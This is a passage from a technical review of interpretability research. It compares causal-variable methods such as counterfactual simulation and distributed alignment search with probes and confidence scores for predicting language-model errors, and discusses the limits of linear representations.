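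The accuracy on the original prompt is 90%. The confidence columns use the first tokens of the answer.

Confidence declines unevenly. At $T=2$ it stays near 0.9 while accuracy falls from 89% to 82%, then drops by more than ten points between Zimbabwe and Panama. Counterfactual simulation stays between 0.916 and 0.947 throughout. At the end of the series it scores 0.931, while first-token confidence at $T=1$ scores 0.693.

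A change in the kind of error could explain this. The model's confidence is probably low when it makes a mistake because it doesn't know a city well, but it may be quite confident when it copies "Suriname" from the examples. Counterfactual simulation can still detect the copying, as in the earlier example of Porto. Separating copied countries from other errors would test this explanation directly, but Huang and colleagues don't do this.

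Some shifts improve confidence scores. The first-token score at $T=2$ gets 0.836 on the original prompt, 0.933 with Vietnamese examples and 0.873 with Japanese labels. The effect of a shift depends less on how it changes the prompt than on whether it produces errors the model is confident about.

### Where the gain comes from

Knowing the right site explains part of the gain. A probe on the last prompt token and a probe at the causal variable's site both score 0.955 on the original PriceTag prompts and 0.895 on the original RAVEL prompts, so the original data give no reason to prefer either. The probe at the causal site scores 2 to 10 points higher on all four variants of these tasks. On IOI, it is already 9 points better on the original prompts, and its lead grows to 20 and 22 points on the variants.

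Huang and colleagues illustrate this pattern by mapping how well a probe predicts correctness at each site in the network. Probes predict well at many sites on the original prompts but at few of them on the altered ones, and these few mostly coincide with the sites where interchange interventions change the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that probes can predict whether an answer is correct even at sites where interventions have no effect.

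In MMLU and UnlearnHP, the causal variable's site is the last token of the prompt, so the two probes use the same activation and their scores differ by at most 0.002. Location therefore can't explain counterfactual simulation's gain over the probes on these tasks. The near-identical scores also suggest that the probe at the causal site uses the whole activation, not only the subspace found by DAS. When MMLU has a fifth option, both probes score 0.694 and counterfactual simulation scores 0.810. That gain must come from the subspace, the swaps or the way counterfactual simulation uses the labels. With new labels, the probes score slightly higher than counterfactual simulation.

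Moving a probe from the last token to the causal site adds 6.7 points on average over the ten variants, and replacing the probe with counterfactual simulation adds another 8.1. This second step changes several things at once. A correctness probe learns from errors on the original prompts, and errors on altered prompts may look different. Counterfactual simulation never trains on errors, and it also tests whether the variable can produce the answer. On RAVEL, the second step adds only 1 to 3 points, so most of the improvement there comes from the choice of site.

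### The effect of parsing the answers

On open-ended tasks, part of the gain comes from parsing the answers, which the confidence scores don't do. The token version of counterfactual simulation doesn't parse them either, and it does much worse:

| Task | Confidence, first tokens, $T=1$ | Counterfactual simulation, token score | Counterfactual simulation, parsed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, original | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.907 |
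| PriceTag, lira signs | 0.631 | 0.624 | 0.856 |
| UnlearnHP, original | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.919 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.739 | 0.655 | 0.772 |

Without parsing, swapping the variable predicts PriceTag errors no better than the model's confidence does. The swaps still have to supply the information, so this doesn't mean that parsing alone produces the gain. But a fairer baseline would use the same parsing rules. One such baseline, missing from the comparison, would sample eight answers to the test prompt, parse them and use the share that agree with the original answer. It would need about as many passes as counterfactual simulation with eight bases, but wouldn't require a causal model.

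In a related study of programming, Campos and colleagues used EigenScore to predict whether at least half of a model's attempts at a problem would pass the tests. EigenScore is an existing method that measures how much the model's activations differ between those attempts. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, EigenScore was close to chance on algorithmic problems (0.504), while a simple confidence score reached 0.877. On more practical problems, the two scored about the same. This is only indirect evidence about how parsed samples would do on PriceTag, because EigenScore doesn't parse answers.

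### Why value probing is often weak

Value probing has the lowest score on the original RAVEL task, at 0.603. Its classifier distinguishes 158 countries, but the 1,024 training prompts that the model answered correctly average only six or seven per country. The classifier's confidence may therefore depend more on how many training examples a country has than on whether the language model is right. On IOI, value probing misses errors that occur after the network has computed the position, but the swaps can detect them.

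These two weaknesses make value probing look worse overall than it is on the other tasks. Without RAVEL, it averages 0.764 on the variants and the correctness probe at the causal site averages 0.748, even though only the correctness probe trains on wrong answers. Value probing leads by 8 points on PriceTag with lira signs and by 14 on the story version of IOI. A researcher who has few marked errors, and whose variable takes only a few values, might reasonably choose value probing.

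The story version also counts against the claim that causal features are always the most robust, since the probe on background variables scores 0.749, well above the 0.665 of the probe at the causal site. The story asks who is likely to receive the object, so the language model may rely on parts of the prompt that the original causal model treats as irrelevant. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports another mismatch between generality and causal effect, in which directions that detected truthfulness across many domains were less effective for changing a model's behaviour than directions specific to one domain. The paper suggests that the general directions could be combinations of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

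### Other model sizes

Huang and colleagues tested three more models, but only on the original form of RAVEL:

| Model | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation, token score | Counterfactual simulation, parsed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (no instruction training) | 0.867 | 0.887 | 0.892 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (main model) | 0.836 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.649 | 0.608 | 0.877 |
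| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.898 | not run | not run |

They conclude that confidence doesn't become much more predictive as models grow, but the evidence is weak. The 13-billion-parameter model is from an older generation, so its low score may have nothing to do with size. Between the two Llama-3-Instruct models, the best confidence score rises from 0.836 to 0.898, nearly matching counterfactual simulation's score on the smaller model. But at a fixed temperature of 1, the first-token score barely changes (0.796 and 0.800).

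Parsing again makes a large difference for the 13-billion-parameter model, raising counterfactual simulation from 0.608 to 0.877. None of these tests uses a task variant, so they don't show whether the advantage under altered prompts extends to models other than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Does a better map give better predictions?

If IIA were a good guide to prediction quality, a researcher could choose a subspace without any examples of errors, and better methods for finding causal variables would automatically improve predictions. Huang and colleagues plotted IIA against AUC-ROC for subspaces of different dimensions and found a positive correlation, but gave no coefficient. On a workshop poster, they made the stronger claim that IIA "reliably predicts" whether outputs are correct.

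The plot covers only the original forms of the tasks, and the correlation breaks down near the top of the scale, where some early-layer subspaces predict correctness poorly. IIA alone can't identify these subspaces, because researchers compute it on inputs the network answered correctly, while AUC-ROC also depends on what happens with the wrong answers. Consider two invented subspaces:

| | Swaps that succeed, right answers (%) | Swaps that succeed, wrong answers (%) |
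|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 98 | 97 |
| Middle layer | 90 | 45 |

The middle-layer subspace would be much more useful for prediction than the early-layer subspace, which has a higher IIA but hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

A low IIA usually rules out good predictions, because if swaps often fail on inputs the model answers correctly, they can't fail much more often on inputs it gets wrong. This would produce a correlation across the full range of IIA but none among the highest values, as in the plot. In the code study, the subspaces with the highest IIA were uninformative in gpt-oss-20b, but Campos and colleagues found that those in Qwen3-Coder, with an IIA of 0.95, still predicted errors. They recommend choosing the layer by how well it predicts errors on held-out data, which requires labelling those errors.

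### Later comparisons

The closest test of these findings on new tasks is the code study from November 2026, in which Campos and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's verdict on its own program was right. The table gives AUC-ROC for predictors tested on the programming language they were trained on, and on a new one:

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
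|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

The results for Qwen3-Coder matched the pattern in the original study. The probe and the causal methods performed equally well on the familiar language, but the probe's performance dropped three times as much when the language changed. Value probing, a causal method, beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a 95% margin of error of 0.021. This advantage was significant but much smaller than on Huang and colleagues' tasks. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant advantage.

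The advantage in Qwen3-Coder came from the learned subspace, since random subspaces of the same size scored only 0.48 to 0.61 on new languages. Swapping gave no further improvement there, but on Huang and colleagues' variants, counterfactual simulation beat value probing by 12 points on average.

The predictors transferred less well to a new type of problem than to a new language. When Campos and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder's predictors on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, the probe and both causal methods fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, below the confidence score's 0.552. In the other direction, the probe reached only 0.516, and the causal methods reached 0.680 and 0.695, slightly above the 0.669 that confidence reached without any training.

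Each problem had up to ten programs, so a predictor could achieve a high AUC-ROC by recognising problems on which the model judges badly, without telling good verdicts from bad ones on the same problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on the same problem, the probe and both causal methods scored between 0.616 and 0.618 for Qwen3-Coder on new languages, and the causal methods lost their advantage. A predictor could likewise do well on RAVEL by recognising obscure cities. This hardly matters for deciding which answers to check, but it weakens the inference that a successful predictor has detected a fault in the computation behind a particular answer.

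The advantage also held only for predicting the model's own judgement. Campos and colleagues used the same signals to predict whether the program was correct. This is a different target because a model can correctly reject a faulty program. On new languages, neither causal method beat the best non-causal one for either model. On familiar languages, a probe given only the problem, before the model had written any code, predicted Qwen3-Coder's success as well as one given the finished program (0.891 against 0.886).

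*Inside-Out* extends the general idea to vision transformers. It extracts a circuit, a graph of the causal interactions between a network's internal representations, and uses it to estimate how well the network will generalise. These estimates are meant for choosing between models before deployment and monitoring a model afterwards, when no labels are available. They describe performance on a whole dataset, so they can't replace a predictor that flags individual answers.

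## Predicting behaviour from internals without a causal test

Counterfactual simulation outperformed correctness probes mainly on altered prompts, which suggests that a predictor needs a causal variable to keep working when the inputs change. The main evidence against this is that Li and colleagues predicted the bracket networks' rules from attention patterns on ordinary strings.

### Networks that learn different rules from the same data

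The training set contained 200,000 strings of up to 40 brackets. Half nested properly, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts the string if

$$o(n) = c(n).$$

The nesting rule also requires that

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

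The two rules give different answers for the string "())(". The value of $o(j) - c(j)$ goes 1, 0, −1, 0, so the counts are equal at the end, but the third bracket violates the nesting condition. The researchers tested each network on 1,000 strings of this kind.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the random seed and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Of these, 66 accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Most of the others fell in between. Eighteen one-layer networks accepted a test string whenever it began with an opening bracket, although this shortcut would have failed on half of the unbalanced strings in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the network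 overrides it on ordinary strings but not on new ones.

A second experiment used 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network should move "does" to the front. It could do so by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" shows which rule the network follows, because the question begins with "Doesn't" under the first rule and "Does" under the second.

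### Attention patterns as predictors

The bracket networks classify a string at a token that marks its end, so Li and colleagues examined how strongly each head attends from that token to each bracket. They looked for heads whose attention separates the brackets that violate the nesting condition from those that don't, on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contain both. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend more to the violations if the last bracket is a violation, and more to the other brackets if it isn't.

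The simplest predictor classifies a network as following the nesting rule if it has at least one such head. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. Of the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head.

For the question task, the researchers looked for a head that puts more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. That is not far above the share for all 79 networks, which the reported figures imply was about two-thirds. Among the 20 networks without such a head, about 40% followed the rule.

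Li and colleagues also tested predictors on bracket networks that they had held out. They compared the head rule with a classifier that uses five general attention statistics, such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, and with one that sees only the training settings. The scores are AUC-ROC, which here measures how well a predictor ranks networks instead of answers:

| Predictor | Held-out networks, familiar settings | Held-out networks, unfamiliar settings |
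|---|---|---|
| Has a head that tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knows how a network was trained, and has seen others trained the same way, gains little by looking inside it. Attention helps when the combination of depth and weight decay is new, although predictions from it are less accurate there too. In the question task, where all the networks share the same settings, the head rule scored 0.76 and the attention statistics 0.72.

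### Heads that work against the rule

To test whether the heads produce the behaviour they predict, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes the attention patterns but leaves the rest of the network in place. Networks with violation-detecting heads then accepted more of the badly nested strings, so those heads had been supporting the nesting rule, whereas networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, so those heads had been suppressing it. Making attention uniform in one head at a time, or replacing each head's pattern with its average, gave the same result. Both types of head correlated about equally strongly with the nesting rule, despite their opposite effects.

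The evidence that a pattern can predict a rule while suppressing it comes from heads that the researchers classified by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as the main predictor does, flattening attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The two classifications differ because a quarter of the heads that match signs on ordinary strings switch to favouring violations on new ones. Heads classified on the new strings are also good predictors, with 94% of flagged networks following the rule, but finding them requires access to the new inputs.

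In the question task, flattening the heads changed use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore call the suppression in the bracket task "a proof of existence" and don't claim it is common.

The ablations also raise a problem for causal methods. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Other parts of the network may compensate for the flattened attention on familiar inputs but not on new ones. If so, a causal test on familiar inputs can miss a component that matters on new ones. Huang and colleagues fit and select their subspaces entirely on the original prompts, so their method depends on causal roles staying the same when the prompts change.

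### The argument for causal evidence

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's scheme to sort claims about networks into associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about a single case. Evidence of one type doesn't establish a claim of a more demanding type. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. An edit to the activations that makes the model refuse works under the conditions tested, but it may still fail on a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported.

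Under this scheme, predicting whether an answer is right requires only an association, but it is hard to know whether the association will last. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task supports broader conclusions only if it rules out other explanations of the model's internals that would also succeed on the task but fail at the real goal. They cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that stopped working when the data changed, because the training data had not determined which features would generalise.

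This is a good reason to distrust a probe tested on only one kind of prompt. It is a weaker reason to prefer interventions, since their results also cover only the conditions tested, as the refusal example shows. Joshi and colleagues set a lower standard for classification than for editing a model's knowledge. Classification requires that a linear boundary still separate the classes in the representation, while editing requires isolating each variable.

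Huang and colleagues hold that a feature is a reliable signal only if the model uses it across many inputs, rather than for a few particular ones. They also use prediction to guide the causal analysis. If two subspaces have a similar IIA, they suggest preferring the one that better predicts correctness.

### Comparing networks and comparing inputs

Both sets of results can be true because the two studies compare different things. Li and colleagues compare many networks on one task. An attention pattern can predict a network's rule if the same training conditions tend to produce both, even if the pattern has no effect on the rule. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics studies that link red hair to people's response to painkillers, where hair colour can help predict the response without causing it.

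Huang and colleagues compare many inputs to one network. The presence of a particular head can't help them predict errors, because the network has the same heads whether its answer is right or wrong. They need a quantity that varies from prompt to prompt and whose connection with errors holds when the wording changes. A variable that the network uses should have an advantage here, as long as the network solves the task in the same way.

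The studies also train their predictors on different data. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 150 networks whose behaviour on the new strings was already known. They tested it on 120 other networks with the same strings, so only the networks were new to the classifier. Huang and colleagues had no labels from the altered prompts. The closest match to this in the bracket study is the test on unfamiliar training settings, where the head rule dropped from 0.85 to 0.73.

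That test also shows that a causal relationship doesn't guarantee a prediction that transfers. Depth and weight decay influence which rule a network learns, and they were the best predictors under familiar settings, but they predicted little better than chance under unfamiliar ones. A likely reason is that their effects interact. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting, but one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting. A classifier that adds separate effects of depth and weight decay can't represent this reversal.

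A predictor can succeed without a causal variable, and having one doesn't guarantee success. The case for using causal variables to predict correctness rests more on how well they did on the altered prompts than on the principle that only features the model uses can be informative. A direct test would take features with and without causal effects from the same network, train a predictor on each kind using the same labels, and apply both predictors to the same change of prompt.

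### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Olympiad mathematics is a much harder test than brackets or prices. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for AI systems, entrants predict whether a model that solves a problem will also solve altered versions of it. They may use the model's weights, activations and output probabilities. Štefánik and colleagues score entrants by the share of cases they classify correctly.

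The alterations include rewording the problem, renaming its variables, moving the same mathematics to another setting, adding irrelevant information and introducing typos. Mathematicians also write trickier versions with the same answer and versions with no solution. GPT-5.2 solved the triangle problem every time in its original form but only 60% of the time after a rewording.

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, the report of a competing team, set out the rule behind the labels. Let $a_0$ be the model's accuracy on repeated attempts at the original problem, and $a_\phi$ its accuracy under alteration type $\phi$. The label depends on the largest drop,

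$$\text{drop} = \max_{\phi}\,(a_0 - a_\phi).$$

A model with $a_0 = 1$ counts as robust if the drop is at most 0.10, and as "spurious" if the drop is at least 0.25. The organisers leave cases in between unlabelled. One damaging alteration is therefore enough to make a case spurious, even if the model performs well on all the others.

The organisers planned 150 problems for training and 30 for testing, half of them previously unpublished. With at least eight models, this would give about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. Ishraq and colleagues worked with a far smaller labelled set of 71 cases from 36 problems.

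The organisers' baselines used a single model with eight billion parameters. A confidence-based classifier scored 69.23% and a probe on the last token of the problem scored 58.37%, while guessing would score 50%. The probe's score is for the best layer, and when a researcher tries every layer and reports the best, some of the apparent success will be luck. Ishraq and colleagues found that the probe averaged 50.1% over all layers, and 55.2% when they chose the layer using data not used for scoring.

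Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the competition's workshop for 11 December 2026. No final ranking or winning method seems to have been public by early December, so the best available evidence is the competing team's report.

### Predicting robustness from difficulty

Ishraq and colleagues noticed that whenever the labelled data contained the same problem for two models, the two labels agreed. Whether an answer survives alteration seemed to depend mostly on the problem, so they built a predictor of problem difficulty. They recorded how many tokens a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote on each of 497 other olympiad problems, and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of that number from a model's activations on the problem text. If the predicted length is below a threshold, the method predicts that the answer is robust.

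| Method | Hidden cases, small models (of 14) | Hidden cases, main track (of 21) | Labelled cases, small models (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every problem, chosen per model | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Length of the problem text | not run | 12 | 24 |
| Difficulty probe | 10 | 14 | 28 |

The gains on the hidden cases amount to one or two additional correct predictions. Results on the 34 labelled cases look better, with an AUC-ROC of 0.88, but the team had used those cases to decide that easier problems should count as more robust. They also submitted constant predictions to the leaderboard, worked out from the scores how many cases of each kind there were, and used those counts to set the thresholds.

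Like the attention patterns, the probe seems to predict reasoning length from something the model doesn't use. The team shifted Qwen's activations along the probe's direction at one layer. The lengths the probe predicted from later layers then rose or fell by about 20%, but the actual length of the model's reasoning didn't change. The team tested only one direction at one strength, so a larger or broader intervention might have had an effect.

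The probe also failed in the way Joshi and colleagues warn about. On MATH, a set of easier competition problems, its AUC-ROC was 0.35, meaning that the easier problems were now more fragile. The labels in the two sets depend on different alterations. On MATH, moving a problem to another setting caused a large drop in 86% of the cases examined, and the organisers had applied this alteration more often to easy problems. In the olympiad sample, the most common cause of a large drop was the version with no solution (43%, though from only seven problems).

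For PriceTag, a task variant is one where the same calculation still gives the right answer. A version with no solution doesn't fit that definition, because the model has to notice that the premises contradict each other and say so. A model could solve the original problem by a sound method and still fail this version, so the label "spurious" can be misleading.

### Why the causal model is harder to write

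In PriceTag, two comparisons describe the solution to every prompt. In the challenge, each problem needs its own causal model. The organisers' program for the triangle problem takes the side lengths $BC$, $CA$ and $AB$, and begins by computing the distance from corner $C$ to a point $X$ on side $CA$:

$$CX = \frac{BC \times CA}{BC + AB}.$$

With sides of 6, 7 and 2, $CX$ is 5.25 and the final answer is 329. With sides of 5, 6 and 2, $CX$ is 30/7. If we copy this value into the first calculation, the program gives 1,403, which would be the counterfactual label. An interchange intervention is easy to define here, but it tests a step in one geometry problem, and a model that solves the problem with coordinates may never compute $CX$.

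It is also unclear where to make the swap in a reasoning model. PriceTag's variables are always at the whole-number part of the price, but a reasoning model may work out $CX$ after 500 tokens on one attempt and 10,000 on another. Once it has written the value down, changing an activation leaves the old value in the text, where the model can read it again. The model might also check its work and correct the copied value, and then the swap would fail even though the model had been using $CX$.

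Counterfactual simulation would also take much more compute here. Ishraq and colleagues let Qwen write up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, and both attempts reached that limit on 141 of their 497 problems. Simulation with eight bases of that length would take about 262,000 forward passes, compared with 784 for a PriceTag answer. The final test allows 160 seconds per problem.

A partial causal model, like the one for RAVEL, might avoid some of these difficulties. It could have one variable, "the premises contradict each other", and an output rule that reports no solution when the variable is true. The same model would apply to every problem and would cover the alteration that most often decides the olympiad labels. However, fitting a map requires examples in which the network correctly reports a contradiction. When Ishraq and colleagues gave one of the competition's models, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B,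 contradictory versions of school competition problems, it didn't point out the contradiction in any of 274 attempts.

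## When a variable is not encoded linearly

Even with a suitable causal model and plenty of examples, DAS can fail if the network encodes a variable in a form that no linear subspace isolates. A more flexible map might succeed. But a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any network appear to follow almost any causal model, so its success may be only weak evidence that the network follows the model being tested.

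### The linear representation hypothesis

DAS relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives a strict form, in which networks encode each concept as a direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a broader form, in which networks encode information in linear subspaces of any dimension. They contrast this with the idea that individual neurons carry information, and with the non-linear representation hypothesis, under which a network may encode information in curved or more complicated shapes.

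The interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that linearity depends on how a feature behaves, regardless of how many dimensions it has. A feature is linear if the network combines it with other features by addition and makes it stronger by scaling it up.

A swap in a linear subspace works if the subspace contains enough information to determine the variable and nothing else that later layers need from the base input. The variable can be a complicated function of the coordinates in the subspace.

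### A variable with no direction of its own

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The variable $v$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If a single direction separated the two values of $v$, there would be weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and a constant $b$ for which $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive when $v = 1$ and negative when $v = 0$. The four possible inputs then require

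$$w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0, \qquad b < 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$. These inequalities can't both be true, so no such direction exists.

Swaps along one direction have the same problem. With a base of $(0, 0)$ and a source of $(0, 1)$, copying the component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which no input produces. Copying the whole plane gives $(0, 1)$, which has the right value of $v$, but it also copies $x_1$ and $x_2$. This matters if later layers use $x_1$ for something else. For example, with a base of $(0, 0)$ and a source of $(1, 0)$, we want $v$ to become 1 while $x_1$ stays 0, so the new activation should be $(0, 1)$. Copying the plane gives $(1, 0)$ instead.

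A non-linear map can make this swap by rewriting each activation as the pair $(x_1, v)$. The base becomes $(0, 0)$ and the source $(1, 1)$. Copying only $v$ from the source to the base gives $x_1 = 0$ and $v = 1$. Converting back to the original coordinates gives the activation $(0, 1)$, as required.

The network may also do this conversion itself. If a later layer computes the product $p = x_1x_2$, then $v = x_1 + x_2 - 2p$ is a weighted sum of three coordinates. A variable that has no direction at one site may therefore have one at a later layer, so it makes sense to try other sites before other kinds of map.

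### Circles that fit inside a plane

The best-known evidence against the strict form of the hypothesis comes from days and months, which language models arrange in circles. If month number $m$ lies at an angle of $30m$ degrees on a circle of radius 1, then February is at 60 degrees and October at 300 degrees, and both have a first coordinate of 0.5. Distinguishing all twelve months therefore takes both coordinates in the plane of the circle, and copying these two coordinates from one prompt's activations to another's copies the month.

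A linear classifier can also identify the month from its position in the plane, because the twelve points are the corners of a convex polygon. It cannot separate odd-numbered months from even-numbered ones, because they alternate around the circle. So whether a linear map is enough depends on which variable the causal model contains.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They used DAS to find linear subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer, and tested them by swapping values between prompts. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number to add gave an IIA above 95%.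 Just after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the answer's IIA reached about 100%. The subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and 16 for hours and ordinary addition.

The model doesn't calculate the answer by moving around the circle of months. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues found that it represents such sums by their positions on several circles at once. For a sum $n$ and a circle with period $T$, the coordinates are

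$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

The circle with period 10 encodes a number's last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position on it. The other circles have periods 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100. When the researchers copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the months question into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

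In the same experiment, the model sometimes gave the wrong month, for example when asked which month is twenty months after October. Copying its internal sum into an addition prompt still produced the right total in 63% of the cases where it was wrong. In those 63%, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Predicting correctness by value probing on the sum would probably miss these errors, because the sum has a clear and correct value.

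Newer models may not use such clean circles. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) found that in Gemma 4 12B, the 11 directions most closely aligned with these circles recovered only 23% of the effect of swapping the full subspace that DAS had learned. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 84%. The paper therefore studied the full subspace, which is still linear, so DAS can be suitable even when an encoding is hard to describe geometrically.

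### Variables that share the same directions

A linear map fails when a network stores two variables along the same directions and later layers have to separate them. Suppose an activation is a single number that stores two digits, the first as whole units and the second as tenths. The activation is 3.7 on the base input, for the digits 3 and 7, and 5.2 on the source input, for 5 and 2. Copying only the second digit from source to base should give 3.2. But the activation has only one direction, so a linear swap either copies the whole number, giving 5.2, or leaves 3.7 unchanged. A nonlinear map that splits each number into its whole part and its remainder could make the swap.

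Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a running activation, can learn nonlinear codes. Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger (2024) trained some to repeat a sequence and found that they stored the item at each position at a different order of magnitude, in layered codes they called "onion representations". Copying a linear subspace can also fail to isolate a variable encoded as the angle around a circle. If the distance from the centre encodes a second variable, copying the circle's plane copies both.

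Probes provide further but weaker evidence. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2021 study by White and colleagues in which non-linear probes recovered sentence structure from language models better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. This suggests that some of the information isn't encoded linearly, but it doesn't establish that the models use that information.

### A carry that DAS could not exchange

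A failed linear map doesn't by itself show that an encoding is non-linear. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the long-addition carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose earlier training checkpoints are also public. Suppose the model adds 1234 and 4321 column by column. No carry enters the tens column, and the answer is 5555. If we copy a carry of 1 into that column from another problem, the answer should become 5565.

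Dalton built pairs of four-digit problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit, and fitted Boundless DAS on 1,024 of them. On 64 new pairs, the swaps produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in an early version of the model and eight pairs (12.5%) in the final one. Both subspaces took up about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, so they weren't too small.

The activations contained some information about the carry. At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted the incoming carry with 71% average accuracy in the early version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Pushing activations along the probes' directions affected the answer no more than pushing them along random directions.

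Dalton considers a non-linear encoding possible but also lists other explanations. The search covered only four layers and two token locations, and gradient descent may have found a poor solution. The carry may be spread over many tokens, or the language model may not use a carry in the way the causal model specifies.

Another of Dalton's experiments makes a non-linear code less likely to be the whole explanation. Dalton copied complete activations between problems, trying every layer and up to eight consecutive tokens, then tested the most promising setting on 64 new pairs and never got the predicted answer. A complete activation contains every code at that site, linear or not, so if later layers relied on any form of the carry there, copying it should have changed the digit at least sometimes. The carry is more likely to be spread beyond the copied activations, or the model may recompute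 it from the digits of the problem.

### Why a perfect match can be meaningless

A researcher who does suspect a non-linear code could replace the linear map with a neural network. The only strict requirement is that the map, $\phi$, be reversible, so that every set of new coordinates corresponds to one activation. A swap then has three steps:

1. Convert the base and source activations to the new coordinates, $\phi(h_{\text{base}})$ and $\phi(h_{\text{source}})$.
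2. Replace the variable's coordinates in the first with those from the second.
3. Use $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back into an activation, and run the remaining layers.

In DAS, $\phi$ is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, there is a map with a perfect IIA for any causal model that gives the right answers, however the network really works. The theorem has five assumptions:

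1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that this is almost certain for a transformer with random initial weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes it the network's clear first choice.
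4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the causal model's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Only countably many activations can occur at a layer, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can assign new coordinates such that each one alone identifies the activation it came from. In a PriceTag swap with bounds of 3 and 8, a base price of 5 and a source price of 9, the swapped coordinates amount to a label showing that "below the upper bound" comes from the price-9 run and everything else from the price-5 run.

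No ordinary run produces this mixture, so nothing yet determines which activation it corresponds to. The proof uses the causal model to find the answer, "no", and assigns the mixture to an unused activation that makes the network answer "no". The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Because the network's output changes continuously, infinitely many nearby activations give the same answer, so an unused one is always available. In effect, the map contains a table of the causal model's answers, and the network only outputs them.

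A linear map cannot store such a table, because its effect on a few directions determines its effect on every activation. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent could find the non-linear map from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

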